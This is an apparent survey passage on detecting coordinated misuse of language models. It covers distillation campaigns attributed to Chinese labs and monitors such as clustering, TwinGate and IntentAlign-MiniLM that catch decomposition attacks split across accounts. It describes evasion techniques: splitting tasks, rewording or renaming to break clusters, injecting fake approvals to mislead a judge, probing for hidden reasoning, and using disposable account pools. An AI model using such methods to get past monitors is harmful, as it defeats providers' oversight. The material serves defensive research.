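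| Company whose agents each have an account | 500 | 30 | 15,000 | 28.3 | 4.5 |

The group of 10,000 tutorial readers has a very low density because they share only one prompt. The class and the company have densities much closer to the campaign's, and without the weights, the company is the densest group.

Cover traffic does not lower a block's density. If the campaign's accounts add thousands of ordinary prompts, the new links go to templates outside the block, and the links inside keep their weights. If the weights depended on how many links each *account* has, the attacker could lower them by adding more links. An attacker who rewrites every prompt for every account, so that the accounts no longer share templates, leaves no dense block unless the provider first groups the rewordings.

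Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by adding 200 fake reviewers and 200 fraudulent products to a sample of Amazon reviews with 2,000 reviewers and 2,000 products. Its F1 score was above 0.95 once the fake block contained at least 4% of its possible links, with or without cover traffic. They also ran it on Twitter's follower graph from July 2009, which had 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion links. FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between them.

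To check the block, the researchers labelled random samples by hand without knowing which users FRAUDAR had flagged. They counted a user as fraudulent if, for example, the user linked to scams, behaved like a bot or no longer had an active account.

| Sample | Share labelled fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Other users with similar follower counts | 25% |
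| Other users chosen at random | 12% |

The block had a much higher rate of fraud than the rest of Twitter, but only about half of its members were labeled fraudulent. Some of the others may have been fraudulent without showing it on their profiles. The share of comparison users labeled fraudulent also doubled when the researchers matched follower counts, so comparing the block only with random users would have made the result look stronger.

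Hooi and colleagues also note that a fraudulent block much less dense than the densest normal ones will probably escape detection. For a model provider, the densest normal blocks may well come from companies that run many identical agents. The provider could remove the blocks it has already explained and run the search again, but an attacker could then try to pass as one of those companies.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

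Anthropic has published the most detailed reports of coordinated use of a language model, though its figures are its own claims about competitors. In February it attributed campaigns to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The signs of coordination differed between the campaigns.

Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods, which it took as a sign that a program was balancing load between them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and several routes of access, which made the coordination harder to see. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and so observed its rapid move to a new model, as described earlier.

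In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). The campaign used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026).

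Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives a much larger total for Alibaba and adds Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the accused companies.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges claimed | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
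| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Not given |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
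| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts in Alibaba's campaign, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a replacement pool. The first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Alibaba's pipeline added the same instruction to every request, which a provider could detect as a shared template.

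The September report also describes a real case of repeated probing, in which one company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic does not say how many accounts sent the test requests. When a kind of request gets past the safeguards for the first time, a provider could check whether many more like it soon follow.

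Other American developers have made similar accusations. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect answers systematically. Music Business Worldwide cites a Bloomberg report that the three developers have agreed to share information about such attempts.

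### What the averages hide

The February average of about 670 exchanges per account combines very different campaigns. If Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall figure. MiniMax's campaign produced almost four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek's produced less than 1%. The average also doesn't show how the exchanges were spread over time.

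The later disclosures allow rough daily rates.

| Activity | Approximate exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|
| Moonshot relaying its customers' requests, over ten days | 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba, average over the period in the June letter | 26 |
| Zhipu, one operation over ten days | 280 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Up to 860 |

These rates are calculated from rounded figures, and the Zhipu rate assumes that the 273 accounts handled all 770,609 exchanges Anthropic counted in the operation. Alibaba's peak was nearly three million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, roughly 33 times the average rate in the June letter. A threshold of 500 exchanges per account per day would have caught many accounts on the busiest day, but the average account in the letter was far below it. Moonshot's relay would have passed almost any volume threshold.

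### How Anthropic named the companies

Identifying who operates a group of coordinated accounts takes further evidence. Anthropic says it relied on correlations between network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It used the metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the campaign with the company's public product roadmap.

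Metadata that points to a named employee is strong evidence if Anthropic read it correctly. A match with a product roadmap is weaker evidence, because many companies release models so often that some dates will match by chance. Some of the later evidence may have come from the requests themselves. The September report describes SenseTime using Claude to write its distillation pipeline, and Alibaba using Claude to develop training infrastructure.

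Outsiders cannot check the attributions from these descriptions, which give no error rates. The accused companies have said little. None of the three companies named in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* still treated the claims as allegations.

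Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the evidence. Its letter asked Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories and restrict their access to advanced chips. Music Business Worldwide notes that music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since laboratories routinely use distillation themselves.

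These doubts are more about whether the conduct was wrong than whether it happened. Anthropic does not allow use of its services in China (The Hacker News, 2026), so the companies would have broken its rules just by using Claude through such accounts. The claim that they trained models on the answers is separate and harder for the provider to establish. Large coordinated campaigns probably took place, since several developers and US government agencies describe them. The exact totals and the role of each company are less certain.

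### Harmless groups that look coordinated

Coordination is common among honest customers too. The table shows which signs three kinds of group would probably produce.

| Sign | Reseller's pool of accounts | Class doing one assignment | Company running identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised timing | Often | Yes, for an evening | Yes |
| Shared templates | Only if buyers share them | Yes | Yes |
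| Evenly divided load | Yes | No | Yes |
| Move to a new model together | If the reseller picks the model | If the lecturer picks it | Yes |
| Replacement accounts | Yes | No | Yes, if other agents take over the work |

A reseller's pool has one operator, so linking its accounts is correct, but treating the whole pool as one campaign would be a mistake. In an illustrative pool of 20,000 accounts that each send 100 requests a day, one buyer might use a fifth of the traffic for distillation. Banning the pool would then stop 400,000 distillation requests a day and 1.6 million others. A single pool can also serve several distillers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

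The provider can instead block only the requests that link the accounts, namely those that use the campaign's template. It can leave the other buyers' requests alone, at least until it has decided what to do about the reseller. Cao and colleagues did something similar at Facebook, where many of the accounts belonged to real people whose passwords or computers attackers had compromised. The researchers cancelled only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster.

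Even looking for a common purpose across accounts' requests fails if the training data consist of honest customers' requests. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime is said to have bought transcripts from data vendors. In both cases the original requests came from people with ordinary questions, so the provider would find no common purpose in them. It might detect the unauthorised resale, but it would need other evidence to show that anyone was training a model on the answers.

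Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company to collect exchanges. The evidence Anthropic gives for this purpose is that the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. This is suggestive, but any reseller whose customers can't buy American models directly might offer the same selection.

A class of students is easier to distinguish from a campaign over a longer period. Suppose each student sends 30 requests in a week, ten of them for the assignment, and only those ten match other students' requests. The similarity between two students is then 10 / (30 + 30 − 10), or 0.2. For two campaign accounts with 25 matches out of 30, it is 0.71. But if the provider uses the assignment's template as a constraint object and treats high similarity on one object as sufficient evidence, the students score close to 1. They also score close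 to 1 overall if they opened their accounts for the course and use them for nothing else. The provider can then look at later activity, because students ask different follow-up questions, vary in how much they use the model and stop after the deadline.

A company running identical agents can show all the signs in the table indefinitely. It usually has no reason to hide that its agents are connected, and they run under one organisation, with one payer and a stable network. The Alibaba accounts, by contrast, had disposable emails and virtual cards. Separate accounts that behave identically deserve more suspicion if they also conceal their connection. Concealment does not prove an attack either, since people also use virtual cards and VPNs for privacy.

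The hardest case is a software vendor whose customers each supply their own API key. If 500 clinics install the same program, the provider sees 500 seemingly unrelated customers send the same templates on the same schedule and switch models whenever the vendor releases an update that changes the model. Random customers are therefore a poor test of a coordination detector, and the provider should also measure how often the detector wrongly flags groups of accounts from known vendors, classes and resellers. This test is needed because a detector can flag harmless coordination, as one nearly always did when the model evaluation described earlier ran from ten accounts.

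Even the content of the requests may not be enough to distinguish an attack from legitimate use. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to run invented personas, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was not visible in any single exchange. An honest companion app could produce the same templates and volume. The signs that distinguished this operation were largely outside the conversations and included throwaway organisations, proxy networks and developer documents showing how the apps hid features from app store reviewers. With the clinics, by contrast, the provider could ask the vendor to confirm its software and then check the answer with a few clinics.

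## Correlating requests across sessions

The methods for finding coordinated accounts look for repetition, such as a shared template or schedule. A decomposition attack may contain none, because each request covers a different part of the task. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who plans to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale marketplaces. An ordinary embedding places each question near other people's questions on the same topic and far from the attacker's other three. To connect the four, the provider has to group requests by a goal that none of them mentions.

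### From near-copies to split tasks

Researchers first built stateful monitors to protect image classifiers. The attacker changes an image slightly, checks the classifier's output and repeats this until the classifier gets the image wrong. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector (2019) and the later Blacklight system (2022) store past queries and look for new ones that nearly repeat them. Brown and colleagues note that most work on stateful defences still concerns images.

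Language model monitors still store past queries and compare new ones with them. Searching for near-copies works against an attacker who sends many rewordings of one forbidden request, but not against the ticket seller.

Anthropic's Clio (2024) clusters similar language model conversations and shows analysts a description of each cluster instead of the conversations themselves, which protects users' privacy. It has surfaced coordinated misuse, but it processes past traffic in batches, so it is better suited to investigating misuse than to blocking it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) points out that reclustering all *N* stored conversations for every new request takes about *N*² comparisons, which is too slow and expensive for live use.

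### What an attacker gains by splitting a task

Splitting a task makes sense only if a guarded model refuses the whole task and a weak, unguarded model cannot do it. Many safety tests do not meet these conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered, rather than refusing, more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Brown and colleagues therefore built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), whose questions meet both conditions. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions into more dangerous ones, then filtered the results.

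| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 |
| Several strong models that are willing to answer agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refuse | 1,227 |
| Two weak models usually get the answer wrong (at least four of five runs) | 50 in biology |

The final set also includes cybersecurity questions. The next table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions that each attack answered correctly. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a model into answering a forbidden question. The improved decomposition uses more pieces and a weak model that the researchers trained on 700 harmless examples of splitting.

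| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Decomposition has the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which resists jailbreaks best. The rise from 1.3% to about 50% overstates the attacker's gain, because GPT-5 scores 1.3% by refusing and an attacker could score higher by guessing. The paper therefore defines uplift as the attack's score minus the score of the weak model alone, which is close to chance. Another limitation is that the answers counted as correct are only those on which strong models agreed.

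GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces, so this attack leaves many refusals that a provider could count, but a more careful attacker may leave fewer. Liao and colleagues split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions, had a model rewrite the questions in neutral language, and put them to eight models. A judge model classed only 3.2% of the 24,000 answers as outright refusals and 7.2% as partial ones. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of partial refusals, at 19.2% of its answers, but a partial refusal by definition still contains something useful. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models tended to give answers that were more useful once combined, though other language models judged how useful they were and no human experts checked those judgements.

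### Monitors that follow one user

A classifier that sees one request at a time has trouble with decomposed prompts. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on decomposed prompts and 0.71 on jailbreaks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After training on a fifth of the test prompts, the classifier reached 0.76 and 0.89, respectively. The harmless items in the decomposition test were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, so the classifier could not rely on topic alone.

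The researchers then gave the monitor a user's history. A simple version checks the most recent requests, up to about 100. It works well if half of them are harmful, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of the window by sending harmless requests. The improved version keeps the 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are, and uses a model to judge whether together they show misuse. In tests with up to 400 requests per user, this buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama-Guard. The benefit seems to depend on how well the model can reason about a collection of requests. Enough harmless filler still raised the false positive rate for users considerably.

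*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also finds that history helps. On synthetic decomposition attacks, all nine models tested had an AUC 0.033 to 0.089 higher when they saw everything so far than when they saw single messages.

In both studies, the monitor starts with the relevant history. But no single account holds that history if the attacker opens a new account for each piece of the attack, so three designs from 2026 first try to find the related requests.

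### Clustering requests from all users

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups requests from all users as they arrive. It handles each request as follows:

1. A standard monitor gives the request and its conversation so far a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a vector.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
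4. Each cluster keeps a buffer of its suspicious entries, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. A second model, the judge, reviews the request if its own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal, or if related clusters have built up enough suspicion. For the latter, the *k* highest scores must add up to more than a set total, and *k* entries must each exceed a minimum.
6. The judge reads the request with the most suspicious related entries, and then allows or refuses it.

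Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 5 and the threshold for the total score is 2. If five accounts each send one request that scores 0.45, the scores add up to 2.25, so the judge reviews the requests, although none would attract attention alone. The judge's instructions are to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one.

The method is fast enough for live traffic because it compares each request with cluster centres. If a million conversations form 10,000 clusters, a new request needs 10,000 comparisons instead of a million.

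The system uses a general-purpose embedding, so it can only group pieces that have something in common. The researchers argue that parts of a hacking task inherit subtle shared features from its goal. In their published examples, one agent lists the text in a program file, another disassembles the file and a third runs it. The instructions differ but all concern the same file. The fake-ticket questions don't share an object in this way, so this design would probably put them in four different clusters.

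The researchers tested the monitor with an attack in which a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, supervises GPT-5.2 agents that each see only a small part of a hacking exercise. The weak model solved none of ten hard exercises on its own, but solved 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. The researchers mixed these attacks into recordings of coding and web-browsing agents doing harmless work. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

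| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

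Clustering caught about 11 percentage points more campaigns at the same conversation-level false positive rate, or halved that rate at the same level of detection. This gain is useful but smaller than one might expect from the paper's opening experiment, in which a standard monitor caught only 20% of distributed attacks at modest false positive rates. In the traffic test, the monitor caught more than half. On real services, attacks also make up far less than one in 100 conversations, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

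The clustering monitor also caught campaigns earlier, though still late enough for an attacker to do a lot first. At the looser threshold, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked, across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could split an attack across several clusters, which fits the idea that requests cluster because they share objects. In response, the researchers compared each request with a set of related clusters instead of only one. The attackers also found that ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers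 added the sorting and duplicate removal in step 4.

The system caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which attackers put fake approvals into their requests to mislead the judge. It was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people who refine a jailbreak reuse versions of it across accounts. The image defences relied on the same weakness.

A cluster may also contain several strangers who have similar interests but no common plan. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) later tested that case with an adapted version of this design.

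### TwinGate

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider sees only the text of each request, with no reliable account, session or network address. They train an encoder (a model that produces embeddings) to place pieces of the same malicious goal close together, even when the pieces have no common topic.

Training works on small batches of requests. For a malicious piece *i*, the quantity to minimise is

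*Lᵢ* = − average over *p* of log [ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₚ* / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zᵢ* · *zⱼ* / *τ*) ]

Here *z* is a request's embedding, *p* runs over the other pieces of the same goal, and *j* runs over everything else in the batch. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the closest requests count. The loss falls when piece *i* moves towards its partners and away from all other requests. Only malicious pieces serve as *i*, and harmless requests appear only in the denominator's sum, so training pushes malicious pieces away from harmless requests but never pulls harmless requests together. Performance collapsed in a symmetric version that clustered harmless requests too.

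The training data also include each complete malicious goal, so that requests for its parts can be grouped by their closeness to it. For example, a request for a script that goes through folders has little in common with other parts of a ransomware project, but it can be close to the project as a whole.

A second encoder keeps its ordinary training and measures similarity of meaning. For each new request, the system takes these steps:

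1. It computes both embeddings.
2. If the ordinary embedding almost matches that of an earlier request, the system repeats its earlier decision.
3. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the trained embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.
4. If neither embedding has a close match, it allows the request.
5. It stores both embeddings and the decision.

Step 2 protects the many people who ask the same popular question, because without it the trained encoder would also place their requests close together. No model reads the requests together, so a block means only that two requests were close in a space where harmless ones should be far apart. The first piece of a new attack therefore normally gets through, and an innocent customer could be blocked if their question happens to be close to a stranger's attack.

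The data set contains 3.62 million requests. They come from 603,842 standalone harmless questions, 250,625 harmless tasks that models split into pieces, and 8,681 malicious goals that the same models split. Using the same models for both kinds of task prevents the encoder from just learning one model's writing style. The researchers set aside a tenth of the goals for testing and presented the requests in order, so the system could use only earlier requests.

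TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the malicious goals and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a window of recent requests wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. In a smaller test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received about 1.65 answers. Requiring three similar earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, reduced the share of goals caught from 77% to 51% and delayed the first block to piece 4.11.

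Small encoders also make the system fast. On four graphics processors (GPUs), it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, with a delay below 300 milliseconds for 99% of them. Filters built on larger models handled about 200 a second on the same hardware. The provider can run the check while the main model is processing the prompt, so customers may not notice the delay.

Memory is a tighter limit. A database GPU with 40 gigabytes held up to six million requests, and at seven million the delay for the slowest 1% rose above 840 milliseconds. At 1,700 requests a second, six million requests cover only about an hour. When the database is full, TwinGate merges similar old entries, and it kept most of its accuracy when the database had room for only a quarter of the traffic. Merging extends the memory to about four hours, but an attacker could wait longer than that before sending the next piece.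 Keeping 30 days of traffic at that rate, about 4.4 billion requests, would take more than 180 such GPUs for each of the two databases, even with merging. Sun and colleagues suggest using industrial databases to store more, but they did not test TwinGate at that scale.

The researchers also tested attackers who adapt. An automated decomposition attack succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. The success rate rose to 16% when another model reworded every piece, and to 18% when the attacker had the encoder's exact weights and optimised the wording against it. The live attack did worse than expected from the main test because its failed attempts also entered the database and made later pieces easier to recognise.

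Sun and colleagues support these results with two mathematical arguments, but these offer less protection than they seem to, and the measured success rates are better evidence. The first argument shows that at most (2*R*/*r*)^*d* pieces can avoid detection, where *R* is the angular radius of the region that useful pieces can occupy, *r* is the smallest angle at which two pieces avoid detection, and *d* is the number of dimensions. If 2*R*/*r* is 1.5 and *d* is 100 (illustrative values), the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁷ pieces. The second shows that the number of tries needed to find an undetected wording grows exponentially with the number of earlier pieces. But if each earlier piece rules out half the possible wordings, the fifth piece takes only about 16 tries.

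### Retrieving requests that share a goal

Liao and colleagues combine a specially trained encoder with a model that reads the requests. The encoder, IntentAlign-MiniLM, has only 22 million parameters. It is trained on pairs of requests from the same task to place them closer together than requests from different tasks. Unlike TwinGate's encoder, it does this for harmless tasks too.

The system retrieves the few past requests whose embeddings are closest to that of each new request. A guardrail, an ordinary language model with safety instructions, then reads the new request alongside the retrieved ones, infers the task they most likely serve, and decides whether that task is harmful.

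The researchers first tested retrieval on 2,005 pieces of tasks that the encoder, IntentAlign-MiniLM, had not seen. They reworded the pieces so that the encoder couldn't rely on matching words. IntentAlign-MiniLM found 64.9% of the other pieces of the same task among the ten closest requests. The best competing encoder, which is more than 25 times larger, found 58.8%.

The guardrail then received five retrieved requests and was scored on the share of pieces from harmful tasks that it recognised as harmful. As a reference, it also received five pieces known to come from the same task.

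| Guardrail | Retrieved by ordinary MiniLM | Retrieved by IntentAlign-MiniLM | Five true pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.7% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

Better retrieval helped every guardrail, but results with IntentAlign-MiniLM are close to those with five true pieces, so improving the encoder further would add little here. In most of the remaining misses, the guardrail had the right evidence. The larger Qwen3-14B did not solve this because it was less likely to label anything harmful. The paper reports 91% precision for Qwen3-8B (the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were correct), but that figure depends on how many harmful tasks the test contains.

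Retrieval itself may be harder in real traffic. When the researchers hid the test pieces among 50,000 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the closest match came from the right task for 95.7% of pieces. This fell to 77.2% after they added five requests per piece that were similar in meaning but belonged to other tasks, so a small number of similar requests caused more errors than a large volume of unrelated traffic. With further competing tasks added, the five encoders tested found the right match for only 51% to 62% of harmful pieces, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

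The test does not measure how early the system would catch an attack. When the system checks one piece, all the other pieces are already in the database, including those an attacker would send later. A live system checking the first piece would have no other pieces to retrieve.

### A harmless project in the three systems

Liao and colleagues use a robotics project to show that harmless work can have the same structure as an attack. Suppose three members of a robotics club use separate accounts. Ana asks how two battery chemistries compare, Ben asks how much torque a motor needs to lift two kilograms, and Chloe asks how to calibrate a distance sensor.

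The clustering monitor gives all three questions suspicion scores near zero. It groups Ana's question with others about batteries, Ben's with others about motors, and Chloe's with others about sensors. No buffer accumulates enough suspicion to trigger the judge, so the system allows all three questions without linking them. It would treat a harmful project the same way if the parts were equally innocent and unrelated.

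Ana's question closely matches one that TwinGate allowed yesterday, so TwinGate repeats that decision. Ben's and Chloe's questions are new, and their trained embeddings should have no close neighbours because training never pulled the parts of harmless projects together, so TwinGate allows them. The embeddings of a harmful project's questions would be close together only if the encoder had learned to recognise goals of that kind.

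IntentAlign-MiniLM does try to reconstruct the project. When Chloe asks about her sensor, it should retrieve Ana's and Ben's questions along with a few from strangers. The guardrail then infers that someone is building a robot and allows the request. But if one of the strangers had asked where security cameras have blind spots, the guardrail might infer that someone is building a robot for burglary and flag Chloe. Liao and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, in which unrelated requests seem to form a harmful plan. The risk comes from combining separate requests, which is also how the system recognises the ticket seller.

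### Comparing the designs

| | Clustering monitor | TwinGate | IntentAlign-MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Cluster centres, and the text of suspicious conversations with session identifiers | Two embeddings and a decision per request | The text and embedding of past requests |
| Delay per request | Close to a standard monitor for about 99% of requests, and longer when the judge runs | Under 300 milliseconds for 99% of requests | A search and a guardrail call for every request |
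| Time to detection | 25.4 harmful steps | Piece 2.65 on average | The test does not measure it |
| Identity | Must tell sessions apart, but need not link accounts | Uses none | Uses none in the tests |

None of the three papers tests another's design, and their results use different units. The clustering monitor's 25 steps are actions by agents working on long hacking exercises, while TwinGate's pieces are single questions. The clustering monitor's detection rate is per campaign, TwinGate's is per malicious goal, and IntentAlign-MiniLM's is per piece.

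The false positive rates also use different units. TwinGate's 0.2% is per request, and the clustering monitor's 1.5% to 4.3% is per conversation. If each conversation contains 20 requests and errors are independent, TwinGate would interrupt about 3.9% of conversations. Its apparent advantage could therefore disappear for long conversations.

The designs also depend on different kinds of evidence. The clustering monitor needs pieces that are slightly suspicious and share something visible, so it suits attacks on a particular computer system. TwinGate can connect pieces on different topics, but its training and test goals come from the same four public collections of harmful requests, so its performance on new kinds of goals is uncertain. IntentAlign-MiniLM has a model read the evidence, which gives a reviewer something to check, but it costs the most to run of the three if every request needs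 a guardrail call. A provider could combine them by forming clusters with an encoder trained on goals and calling a judge only for suspicious clusters, but nobody has published a test of this.

Zero data retention contracts rule out IntentAlign-MiniLM, which needs the text of ordinary requests. The clustering monitor keeps text only for suspicious conversations, so it could be used under a contract that lets the provider retain flagged content. TwinGate keeps embeddings instead of text, but the provider may still need permission to keep them.

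## What cannot be detected when identities cannot be linked

TwinGate and the other session-correlation systems try to recognise a split task from the content of its pieces. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, from August 2026, argues that such monitors cannot reliably stop an attacker whose identities the provider cannot connect, unless they also refuse many honest customers. Its lead author, Bowen Sun, also led the work on TwinGate, so the paper partly reassesses his own approach.

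### Two worlds with the same traffic

The argument has four premises:

1. The provider's model refuses the whole harmful task, and the attacker's own model cannot complete it unaided.
2. The task splits into pieces that the provider should allow when it sees them alone, because honest customers ask for the same things.
3. The attacker can send each piece from a different linkable group and combine the answers outside the service.
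4. The provider sees every request, its timing and its group, but not what happens to the answers.

Suppose three accounts each request one of three pieces, A, B and C. The accounts could all belong to one attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers who each need one answer. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, any monitor makes the same decisions in both. It must therefore either let the attack succeed or refuse at least one of the strangers.

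A more sophisticated monitor would face the same limit, because the proof holds even for a monitor with unlimited memory and computation and a perfect list of which request provides which piece. Embeddings, risk scores and draft answers don't help either, because the provider computes them from the same requests and gets the same values in both worlds.

This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that a provider can't be certain it is seeing an attack, and providers rarely need certainty. If three strangers almost never ask for A, B and C on the same afternoon, the provider can reasonably guess that it is seeing an attack. The paper needs a stronger assumption about honest customers to show that such guesses would often flag them by mistake.

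### The price of blocking

A matched control is a harmless request for the same capability as one piece of an attack, made by someone who does not combine the answer with the other pieces. For example, an attacker and an honest programmer might both ask for a function that reads a certain type of file.

The stronger assumption is that the provider has no reason to suspect the attacker's request more than any of its matched controls. A monitor that blocks the attacker's request 30% of the time must then block each matched control 30% of the time.

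One missing piece is enough to stop a task, so the cheapest policy is to block the piece that has the fewest matched controls. Let *D* be the sum of these smallest numbers over all tasks, and let *B* be the average number of matched controls that the monitor blocks during a campaign. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, no monitor can push attack success on its least protected task below

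attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

A monitor can reach this limit with one weighted coin toss per campaign. With probability *B*/*D*, it blocks every request for the chosen piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

The paper applies the formula to 91 tasks with 365 pieces and one matched control for each piece. Every task's rarest piece then has one control, so *D* is 91.

| Matched controls blocked, on average | Share of all 365 | Lowest possible attack success |
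|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 3.65 | 1% | 96% |
| 45.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 91 | 24.9% | 0% |

A provider that will refuse only 1% of these honest requests can therefore stop only 4% of attacks. If every piece has 32 times as many matched controls, the percentages stay the same, but the provider blocks 32 times as many honest requests.

If honest customers never ask for one of the pieces, the service can block that piece without refusing any of them. The bound is therefore severe only when every piece of the task has ordinary uses.

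### When the provider can recognise honest customers

Honest customers often return, so the assumption that the provider cannot tell them from the attacker can fail. The paper's main data set has 11,393 matched controls for the same 91 tasks, and *D* is 1,998. If every honest request comes from a new group, as the attacker's do, stopping all the attacks also means blocking 1,998 controls, or 17.54% of them.

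The monitor can block far fewer controls if all the controls for a piece come from one stable group, such as a company that needs the same function every day. It can then block the first request from each new group and allow requests from groups it has seen before. This stops every attack and blocks about 0.80% of the controls, or roughly one per task.

Most arrangements between these extremes are closer to the bad extreme. The researchers randomly assigned the honest requests to groups 800 times and applied the rule that blocks newcomers, with a limit of 1% of controls. Median attack success was 80%, and it was between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten assignments.

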